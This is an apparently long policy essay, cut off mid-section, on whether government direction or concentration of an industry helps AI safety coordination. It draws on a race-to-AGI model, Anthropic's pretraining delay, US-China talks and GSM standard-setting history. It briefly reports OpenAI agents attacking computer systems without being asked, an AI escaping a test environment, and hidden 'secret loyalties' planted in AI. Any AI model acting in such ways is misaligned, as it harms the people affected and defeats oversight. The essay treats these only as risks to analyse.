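# Does state direction of an industry make coordination on AI safety easier or harder?

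## What state direction means and what safety coordination requires

State direction of an industry means that a government uses more than general law to shape what companies do. It may own the companies, appoint their managers, license them, finance them, buy from them or set them targets. Safety coordination means that the companies in an industry adopt the same safety standard, keep to it, and share what they learn about danger. Governments have directed telephone networks, nuclear plants, drug factories and coal mines, with safety records that range from very good to catastrophic. The results might differ because a ministry that can order every plant to fit the same safety valve can also order an engineer who distrusts the valve to keep quiet.

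State direction of AI became a practical question in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) described a proposal, under discussion among US officials in June, for the federal government to buy into the leading developers. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a newspaper report that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was floating a five percent stake for US sovereign funds in each leading AI company. Others want to nationalize the companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, proposes turning both companies into government agencies, with research run like the national laboratories and computing run like a water or power utility. In October Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI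 Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

A related idea is to merge the developers into one government-backed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what such a project would need, without endorsing it. Nationalisation might not be necessary. The Defense Production Act is a US law that lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control scarce supplies. The government could perhaps use it to claim so much computing hardware that nobody else could train a leading model, though the extent of that power is uncertain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a US-led partnership between companies and several allied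 democracies.

The other side wants many companies competing under ordinary law. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), written for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, opposes everything from Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a 50 percent public stake down to small profit-sharing deals. Thierer argues that competition is how people find out which technical ideas work, and that a government with a stake would have to pick the winners itself. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. OpenAI has been on this side too. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published a month before the reports of Altman's equity idea, calls for a federal framework that builds on state safety laws and for a stronger CAISI, the government's main body for frontier AI safety.

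Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had signed a statement that fits neither camp. They asked Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary.

### Direction and concentration

A single national project would put the government in charge and replace several developers with one. The second change is an increase in concentration, the degree to which an industry's activity lies with a few companies, whoever directs them. People arguing about a single project tend to confuse the two changes, so they credit the government with a benefit of having fewer rivals or blame it for a fault of monopoly. Either change can happen without the other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which leans against merging but with great uncertainty,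 points out that a government could restrain a race between several projects by regulating them.

Crossing the two gives four cases.

| | Few companies | Many companies |
|---|---|---|
| State-directed | The Soviet nuclear ministry | China's AI developers |
| Private | The Bell telephone system before 1984 | Makers of generic drugs |

The Soviet Union's Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran uranium mining, nuclear weapons production and much of the country's reactor design. The state owned it, and it had no domestic competitor. The generic drug industry is the opposite, with many competitors and no state direction. Once the patents on a medicine expire, any company that satisfies the drug regulator can sell its own version, and many do for common medicines. The regulator's approval does not count as state direction here, because every applicant faces the same test and no official tells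 a company which drugs to make.

Bell is the hardest case to classify. It was privately owned and ran most American telephone service, making its own equipment, until an antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984. But public commissions approved its prices, and its monopoly depended on their tolerance. It belongs in the private row because its own managers and engineers decided how the network worked. Both axes are matters of degree, and most industries will look somewhat mixed, as Bell does, when examined closely.

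Ownership is only one way to direct a company. A state-owned company is one in which a government holds the controlling stake, and Altman's five percent would fall far short of that. It could still be state direction if officials used the shares to influence decisions. Chinese usage is looser. *China's AI Policies*, a working draft by Jernite, Chen and colleagues that surveys Chinese policy up to May 2026, also applies the label "state-owned" to companies with minority government holdings.

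### The five steps of safety coordination

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so one that called for special care two years ago may be ordinary now. A safety evaluation is a test, run by the developer or an outside body, of whether a model can or does act dangerously. For example, it might test whether the model can help somebody design a biological weapon, or whether it tries to deceive the people overseeing it. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it behaves. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and sell access through their own servers, where they can change a model or switch it off. A developer that releases a model with open weights lets anyone download them and cannot withdraw the model afterward.

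Coordination on safety has five steps: setting a standard, adopting it, checking compliance, reporting danger, and correcting the standard. It helps to consider them separately because a government may have what one step requires but lack what another does. Adoption, for example, depends mostly on power, while reporting depends mostly on candour.

Setting a standard takes technical knowledge and enough agreement to write that knowledge down in a testable form. The AI field is weak on both. Hastings-Woodhouse compared the safety frameworks that companies had written for themselves by 2025. OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations whenever "effective compute" (a measure that combines raw computing power with gains in efficiency) doubled. Anthropic's called for them after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. Only xAI had named the exact tests it would use, and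 it had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

Competitors also need permission to talk to each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes worry inside the laboratories that cooperating with a rival, even on safety, could bring an antitrust investigation. A ministry that owns the whole industry does not have this problem. But if every plant uses the same design, one flaw can disable them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

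Adopting a safety standard means each company has to accept a burden that its rivals may avoid. Competition can then reduce safety effort, in a race to the bottom. It can also increase safety effort, in a race to the top, where customers or regulators can recognize safer products and reward them. Companies can adopt a standard through a voluntary commitment, or a government can impose one by mandate. OpenAI's charter, for example, voluntarily commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Nobody outside OpenAI is in a position to enforce that promise, and OpenAI decides what counts as close.

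Checking compliance requires access to the plant or the model, the skill to understand what is there, and independence. State direction complicates independence. Outside scrutiny means checking by people whom neither the company nor its political sponsors control, such as independent regulators, courts, journalists and foreign partners. An inspector who answers to a minister whose ministry owns the factory does not provide outside scrutiny, however competent the inspector is. Companies sometimes practice peer regulation, inspecting and disciplining one another through a body they fund. Its independence depends on who can overrule it.

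Checking also requires a specific standard. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, companies training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order never required any particular evaluation, so a company could comply without testing for the dangers that mattered. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

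Internal dissent means warnings or objections from people inside a company or ministry. The people closest to the work will usually see a problem first, so they need a way to reach someone with the power to act, and some assurance that using it won't end their careers. For a government AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report on a regular schedule, after every set increase in computing, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. The threshold for reporting should be well below the threshold for halting. Dissenters would get a representative to argue their case anonymously, and the channel would have to settle the dispute instead of just recording it.

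One of the precedents in that proposal shows that governments can build fast channels for urgent information. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC to carry urgent intelligence to the president, and within a year it had cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one. But CRITIC carried news about foreign threats. A reporting system for AI, or for a reactor, most needs to let people tell their superiors that the superiors' own project is unsafe.

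Correcting the standard requires the evidence from the earlier steps, the authority to change the rule, and someone willing to admit that the old rule was wrong. It may mean stopping work altogether. Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause, and would have Congress give an expert board the legal power to refuse the next training run. Open weights make correction harder, since a new rule does nothing about copies already on other people's machines. But they also make checking easier. Jernite and colleagues argue that open releases allow independent evaluation beyond what a developer does in-house. A country whose companies mostly publish their weights has therefore traded some ability to correct for easier checking, whether or not anyone intended it.

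### China and the United States on the grid

China's AI industry belongs in the state-directed row and the "many" column, although estimates of the number of developers vary. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of developers. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) puts the number of companies developing models at about 50. Jernite and colleagues give a narrower and firmer count, of organisations that since the start of 2025 have published the weights of an original model with at least 250 billion parameters. Fifteen are Chinese, four are American and eight are from elsewhere. This count understates the American side because it leaves out developers that have not published the weights of their models of that size.

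The Chinese companies do compete with one another. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, found that they were still competing aggressively on price even as their models grew. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big names from other parts of the tech industry joining the competition.

Most of these companies are private, but the state influences them in several ways. The most distinctive is the party cell, a unit of the Chinese Communist Party inside an organisation. Company law requires firms to accommodate one, and according to Wu, more than 92 percent of large companies had one by 2023, supervising the board's decisions. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also lists record fines, board seats for state entities and compulsory registration of algorithms. It finds that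 state control tightens when Beijing feels technologically strong and loosens when it feels behind, so China's place on the grid shifts over time. Jernite and colleagues report that state investment funds and state-owned companies invest in model developers and computing centres. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, aptly calls the combination "managed pluralism".

The United States starts in the private row and the "few" column. Gul counts three frontier champions. Jernite and colleagues used a wider, rougher measure, the combined market value of big companies with major stakes in AI, including unlisted developers such as OpenAI. The total was about 38 percent of the value of the US stock market, against about 23 percent for the equivalent group in China. This measures how much of the economy depends on AI companies, not quite how few of them there are, but the American figure comes from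 far fewer companies than "dozens" would suggest.

American companies are also drifting towards the state-directed row. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the administration announced an agreement with AI companies, and that the vice president praised working with them over regulating them. The federal government also buys their products, and has used procurement rules and national-security designations to pressure individual developers. Jernite and colleagues observe that this pressure works so well because so few providers control access to the leading models. So the two axes are separate ideas but related in practice, because a government can pressure a few companies much more easily than many.

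### Wu's argument that the two countries are converging

Wu, a lawyer writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, thinks the contrast between a directed China and a free-market America is overdrawn because each country is moving away from its old model. Washington has taken up industrial policy in the name of national security. The CHIPS Act of 2022, for example, offers $39 billion in incentives for building semiconductor factories and requires recipients to cut certain ties with China. But the Constitution limits what the federal government can make the states do, so much of the work falls to states and companies. In China, Beijing still sets the goals, but local governments and firms have wide discretion over how to meet them. The tech industry fills the gaps left by both arrangements. Wu calls the result "techno-federalism", in which companies act as a third regulator beside central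 and local government.

The American evidence is mostly about influence over state law. Workday, which sells software for managing employees, drafted a model AI bill, and its wording appeared verbatim in bills in six states. Start-ups threatened to leave California over SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and a way to shut down large models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The Chinese evidence is mostly about e-commerce. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao has its own elaborate rules, and in more than 98 percent of the e-commerce cases in one study, the court upheld the platforms' rules and enforcement decisions. Nearly all of those cases went to a court in Alibaba's home city, which Wu concedes suggests local favouritism as well as deference. The Carnegie Endowment describes a case closer to AI safety, in which Chinese regulators softened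 a draft rule on generative AI in 2023 after scholars objected in public and companies, including Baidu, lobbied in private.

This is decent evidence that companies help write the rules in both countries. It is weaker evidence about safety coordination, because a company that gets a bill weakened has not agreed with its rivals on anything safer. Wu also says the convergence is only partial. The party's central leadership can suspend, amend or spread any local experiment, whereas the Constitution protects American states from that sort of control. On this reading, Beijing has always had the authority to rein in local governments and has lacked only the capacity. That difference matters a lot for the adoption step, because Beijing can remove next year the discretion it allows this year.

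Wu also expected federal inaction in the United States to continue, but within a year officials were discussing equity stakes. The September accord fits the theory better, because the government intervened by agreement with the companies it meant to steer.

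## How the number of competing developers affects safety effort

Supporters of a single national AI project expect it to end the race among American companies and so leave more time for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that helps in judging how much a race harms safety and how a merger would change that. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions. The model treats the number of teams and the hostility between them as separate quantities, which is useful because merging American companies would leave fewer rivals but might make the remaining rival abroad more hostile.

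### The race model

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins the race and builds its AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ measures how much skill and resources matter compared with recklessness. When μ = 1, abandoning every precaution helps a team as much as rising from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

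Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all the teams face the same problem and choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has.
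- Each extra win replaces a rival's win, so the team's expected value goes from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se. Its total gain is ε × se/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne).

If μ/(ne) comes out above 1, every team takes every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne).

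The number of rivals affects a team's safety effort only because safety work takes time. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so the flaws in its design will probably never hurt anyone, and it has little reason to spend time fixing them.

Because every team makes the same cut in its precautions, each still wins with probability 1/n, and the only effect is to make the winner more dangerous. With five teams, e = 0.4 and μ = 1, s is 0.5 in equilibrium and each team can expect a payoff of 0.34. If all five took every precaution, each would expect 0.68. But trust alone wouldn't sustain an agreement to do so, because a team that quietly cut its precautions by ε from full safety would gain 0.4ε and lose only 0.2ε. The teams need someone to enforce the agreement, which is the best argument in the model for a domestic mandate or an international treaty.

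### Five companies or two countries

Suppose a government merges companies until only two projects are left in the world, one in each of two countries. μ is still 1 in the table.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

If enmity stays at 0.4, the merger removes the danger completely. If the merger turns a commercial race into a national one and enmity rises to 1, it doesn't reduce the danger at all. Only the product of n and e matters, so going from five teams to two is worthwhile as long as enmity rises by less than two and a half times. These percentages show that the danger depends on enmity as well as the number of rivals. They aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure e or μ for real companies.

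Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of rivals the same enmity, though they mention that it could vary. Letting it vary makes the case for merging developers somewhat stronger. Suppose two countries have two developers each, and each developer has an enmity of 0.2 towards its compatriot and 1 towards the foreigners. Safety then depends on the average enmity, about 0.73, and comes out at about 0.34. If both countries merge their developers, safety rises to 0.5, because foreign enmity was already at the model's maximum and the mergers cannot raise it. Merging therefore fails to improve safety only where enmity between the countries can still increase.

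If every developer in the world merged, the race would end, and the single remaining team would take every precaution because it would have no competitors. Proposals for a national or Western project would not merge every developer.

### Why knowing more about rivals raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They found that the risk is higher when teams know more about capabilities.

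If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(ne − e + 1), or full safety if x is large enough. More capable teams therefore take more precautions. The most capable team still wins, so the risk of disaster comes mainly from cases where even that team is weak.

If every developer's capability is public, the leader knows the size of its lead over the runner-up, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, where s is the leader's safety, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. A leader with a large lead can be careful, but with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, it takes a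 90 percent risk of disaster to stay in front.

Applying these formulas to the two arrangements that tied earlier gives the following chances of disaster, again with μ = 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The two national projects are the more dangerous arrangement once capabilities are public. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because a larger field is more likely to include a team capable enough that it doesn't need to take risks.

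This complicates the usual advice that developers should share more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that hostile teams might be better off keeping their capabilities secret, but add that secrecy hinders the trust teams need to reach any agreement. The model covers only information about capability, so it doesn't imply that sharing reports of failed safeguards is harmful. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since rivals who are warned that an AI has broken out of its test environment also learn that it is able to.

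### One Western project or several

Forethought sets out the case for a single project before arguing against it. A single project would have no other Western developer to beat. Pooling the West's computing power could also speed up the project and lengthen its lead over China (a larger Δ in the race model), which would let it slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. Security would probably improve, because thieves would have fewer systems to attack and the government would supply its best protection. Monitoring should be easier, since inspectors would have to understand one organisation instead of several with different methods.

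The benefits of a single project might be smaller than they look. Teams inside it can race against each other for computing power or the director's favour. China might respond by merging its own developers and speeding up, in which case the American lead would stay the same or shrink. It might also try to hold the project back, and Forethought's example is a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project would be harder to steal from but a more valuable target, so attacks would probably be more serious and come earlier. And if the government had presented the project to voters as the way to beat China, a president would find it difficult to pause it at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

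Forethought also thinks that centralising would add bureaucracy and reduce innovation, which would slow progress. People who think AI is moving too fast would welcome that. But slowing down at home only helps if the rival abroad does too. Otherwise the gap closes, and a narrow gap leads to the worst choices when capabilities are public. So critics who say a national project would be too slow and supporters who want it to be slow disagree about whether China would slow down too.

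Merging would also end the race to the top, in which companies compete to be more responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an example from Anthropic, the AI developer he runs. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Competing companies also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

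That is one chief executive's account of his own company's strategy, so it is weak evidence for how strong the effect is, but it describes a mechanism missing from the race model, in which safety is only a disadvantage to the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts the mechanism but doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile. To lead on safety, Anthropic also has to stay near the front on capability, which pushes everyone else to go faster, and Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what is needed. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. He also says that a company can improve other companies' safety practices without being at the front, though less effectively, and Mowshowitz reasonably asks why Anthropic must then lead.

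Forethought opposes a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It could also keep its best systems to itself, since no rival would be selling something similar, which would make a coup easier. Someone could more easily build a secret loyalty into the AI, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, if no independent experts were looking for it. Part of the worry is about government direction itself. There is only one president, so with fewer projects, each would work more closely with the White House.

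Supporters can reply that good design would deal with much of this. The project could license many companies to adapt its models and compete in selling them, and Congress could limit its right to lobby or buy media companies. Forethought answers that a powerful project could later ignore such policies, whereas a company must respond to its competitors to survive. This seems right, but it concerns how long the safeguards would last, and people could raise the same doubt about any law restraining several companies.

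Such a law is Forethought's alternative to merging, and in the race model it sets a minimum for s without changing n. Forethought thought in 2024 that this was quite feasible, but two years later Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of what the American legislation might contain, so progress has been slow. The minimum also applies only to teams subject to the law, and a foreign developer can still win by going below it.

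### Anthropic's delay

In a Nash equilibrium, no team gains by becoming safer on its own. Yet Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had done something like that. It had delayed pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and the security around its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capability to projects such as alignment.

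Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These companies know roughly where they stand and the gaps are small, and the race model predicts the least safety under these conditions.

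The delay may have slowed progress less than it seems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of how quickly AI will take over AI research, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thought this slightly too low. Research continues while the big training run is on hold, so most of the progress still happens. The delay is therefore a poor counterexample to the race model, although losing 100 people from capability work is a real sacrifice that the six-week figure leaves out.

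Another precaution would cause a longer delay. Amodei proposes that companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and a 14-day wait by about four weeks, if companies kept to it throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

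A company that skipped a 60-day wait could therefore gain about four months on rivals who were a few months away. This corresponds to a low μ, where recklessness helps a company as much as skill does, and the problem may get worse. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The more research AI does, the more a company loses by leaving its newest model idle. On this reading, Anthropic's behaviour fits the race model fairly well. It took the precautions that would set it back less on its own, and asked the government to make every developer take the one that would set it back more.

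### Amodei's conditions and the talks with China

Amodei first argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded the November one. By then, AI had started to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would not gain that much time.

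In the November essay, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A week later he opposed a pause by the United States alone but said he would support a global one that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low", and added "but we should try". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he also doubted whether such an agreement could last, and preferred national rules and controls on chip exports.

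In the race model, a team with high enmity towards one rival behaves this way, giving up speed only if that rival does too. Lifland disagrees about the order of events. He would have the United States pause first, to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so some international agreement is probably unavoidable. The disagreement depends on whether China would see a pause as a sign of good faith or as a chance to catch up, and there is little evidence either way.

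In his September essay, Amodei proposed a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported a hostile answer from China's commerce ministry within two days. In the race model, export controls have two opposing effects on the leader's safety level, Δ/e. They widen the gap between leader and runner-up (Δ), which raises it, and they increase enmity (e), which lowers it. If both double, the safety level does not change.

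The two governments kept talking anyway. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' September meeting. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share research. Amodei's November essay welcomes one result, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps with reporting and may slightly reduce enmity, but it doesn't set safety standards or limit how fast anyone develops AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. Such a threat might bring China into negotiations,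 but it would hardly make the two sides less hostile.

### Whether state direction makes a treaty more credible

A promise to slow down is credible if the government can make its companies obey and other countries can tell whether they have. State direction helps with obedience. Beijing can pressure its developers through party cells, finance and licensing, without a new law. Washington would probably need legislation to slow the whole industry, and a court could strike it down or the next Congress could repeal it. Even a voluntary deal among American companies could face antitrust challenges.

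State control also makes it easier to cheat in secret. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded a hidden weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian state organisation. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only when senior scientists began defecting in 1989. Secrets leak from American companies too, but a worried employee there can go to a journalist, a court or a member of Congress, and foreign governments can learn about the problem from news reports.

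Inspectors can make up for some of this. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a state-owned Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a privately owned one in Utah. Each group checked what left the gates, and the arrangement worked at both factories. Amodei's outside evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, are a domestic version.

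AI is harder to inspect than missiles. A very large training run uses a lot of chips and electricity, so outsiders might notice if one started during a pause. They would almost certainly not notice if a company used its newest model for research on day 10 of a 14-day wait. To detect this, an inspector would need to be inside the company, close to the algorithms and weights that each country most wants to keep from the other. Published weights don't solve this problem, because foreigners can test the finished models that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release but can't see what the developers did with them beforehand.

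Fewer developers are easier to inspect, whether or not the state directs them. Inspectors could plausibly cover three or four American companies. Covering dozens of Chinese developers would take many more inspectors, and Beijing would have to let them in. If Beijing refused, its power to order every developer to stop would do little to reassure Washington, which would have to take Beijing's word that it had given the order.

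## How governments impose one technical standard

A government that orders an industry to adopt a standard still has to make companies comply. It can refuse a licence to any company that uses something else, reserve radio spectrum for the approved technology, buy only products that meet the standard, or appoint managers who will cooperate. Governments have done all of these with mobile phones. The second generation, the first digital one, is an especially useful case because Europe and the United States faced the same choice within a few years of each other and chose differently.

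### GSM in Europe

In the 1980s most western European countries had one analogue mobile system each, and a phone bought in one country often did not work in the next. State direction had caused much of the problem. According to Gruber and Verboven (2001), *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, most governments saw mobile phones as another business for their state-owned telephone monopoly and a way for national equipment makers to improve their skills.

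In 1982 CEPT, the joint body of Europe's post and telephone administrations, set up a working group called Groupe Spécial Mobile, or GSM, to write a common digital specification. After trials of several prototypes, nearly all the members preferred the same radio design by early 1987, but France and West Germany wanted another, which their own manufacturers had developed. They gave it up only when their ministers met those of Italy and Britain in Bonn that May and agreed on the majority's choice.

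A month later the Council of the European Communities, in *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987), told member states to reserve two blocks of radio spectrum by 1 January 1991 for a digital service built "to a common specification". The directive does not name GSM, but an operator that wanted a different system would have had no reserved frequencies to run it on. In a later decision on the same spectrum, *ERC/DEC/(94)01* (1994), CEPT reasoned that manufacturers and operators would invest only if they were confident that the frequencies would be available on time and across Europe.

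In September 1987 network operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum promising to deploy GSM on the same frequencies. Most of the operators were state monopolies whose heads answered to governments, so a few signatures committed most of the western European market. In early 1988 they put their first networks out to tender at the same time, which gave manufacturers a reason to build equipment for a standard not yet in use. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) reports that Europe had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993, and that every European country had at least one GSM operator by March 1995. *The GSM standard* (Pelkmans) attributes GSM's success to coordination between public and private bodies at several levels.

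The standard did not depend on keeping the monopolies. Germany awarded a GSM licence to a private competitor in 1989, and other countries followed, so a growing number of companies in Europe used the same technology.

### Four systems in the United States

The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), imposed a single analogue standard in the early 1980s, so American phones worked nationwide while European ones stopped working at the border. Europe and the United States swapped policies for digital phones. In 1994 the FCC set aside new spectrum, which it began auctioning that December, and it let the winners use any recognised technology. American carriers adopted four systems, GSM, TDMA, CDMA and iDEN, and a phone made for one generally did not work on the others.

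The lack of a single standard mattered less than it sounds, because the networks were connected and a customer of one could call a customer of any other. By 2003, according to Gandal and colleagues, three of the four systems had nearly equal nationwide coverage, and no regulator had required it. A customer who changed company might need a new phone, and an American with a CDMA phone could not use it in Europe. Manufacturers and operators bore most of the remaining cost, because the expense of designing equipment for each system was spread over a smaller market.

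### Which policy did better

Gandal and colleagues note that many people call GSM a great success of European telecommunications policy and the American approach a great failure. They are right not to take a side. The FCC's first auction ended in March 1995, about three years after European carriers began selling GSM service, so the United States would have been behind even if it had picked a single standard.

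Gruber and Verboven provide a better test, using data on 140 countries from 1981 to 1997 to estimate how fast mobile phones spread under different policies. Of the 118 countries with analogue networks, 105 had a single system, as did 79 of the 87 with digital networks. In the more detailed estimates, competing analogue systems slowed the growth in users by about six or seven percentage points a year. But the effect is roughly zero in another estimate, which allows for lasting differences between countries in how quickly people first took up mobile phones. The digital estimates also suggest that competing systems slowed growth, but they are very imprecise because only eight countries had competing digital systems.

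Growth sped up markedly when a country let digital operators compete. Here too, a government could direct an industry without concentrating it, and growth was probably fastest with one standard and several operators. *Entry, standards and competition*, which also compares countries, found that a common standard brought digital service sooner and spread it faster, but that operators sharing a standard competed less on price than operators with rival ones.

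A common standard can also slow down research. Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, model two companies that can each invest in improving a technology. Under a common standard, they share any improvement, so a company gains nothing from its own success if its rival also succeeds. If the companies keep separate standards at first, one that succeeds alone can still agree to merge them later, on better terms because its technology is superior. Both companies therefore spend more on research while the standards are separate. Under some conditions, customers also benefit.

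CDMA can usually carry more calls than GSM in the same amount of spectrum, and operators were able to adopt it in the United States and other countries that allowed competing systems. European manufacturers then built their own third-generation standard, WCDMA, on the same kind of coding. The European mandate for that generation went badly at first. Operators were supposed to launch by the end of 2002, and none in the European Community met the date with WCDMA. Gandal and colleagues point out that in January 2003 WCDMA had 160,000 subscribers worldwide, against nearly 32 million for its American-designed rival. WCDMA later overtook that rival, so a judgment made in 2003 would have been too harsh.

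European governments were also slow to undo the original mandate. The second-generation band stayed reserved for GSM until *Directive 2009/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) opened it to other systems, 22 years after the first directive. An AI safety standard could last too long in the same way, especially because the best methods change every year.

### WAPI and TD-SCDMA

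China used mandates partly to build up its own industry, starting with Wi-Fi. It had a legitimate security complaint, because the original Wi-Fi encryption was badly flawed and researchers had published practical attacks on it in 2001. According to a timeline from ANSI, the American standards institute, China issued its own wireless network standards in May 2003, with new encryption called WAPI, and made them compulsory from December. It later moved the deadline to June 2004.

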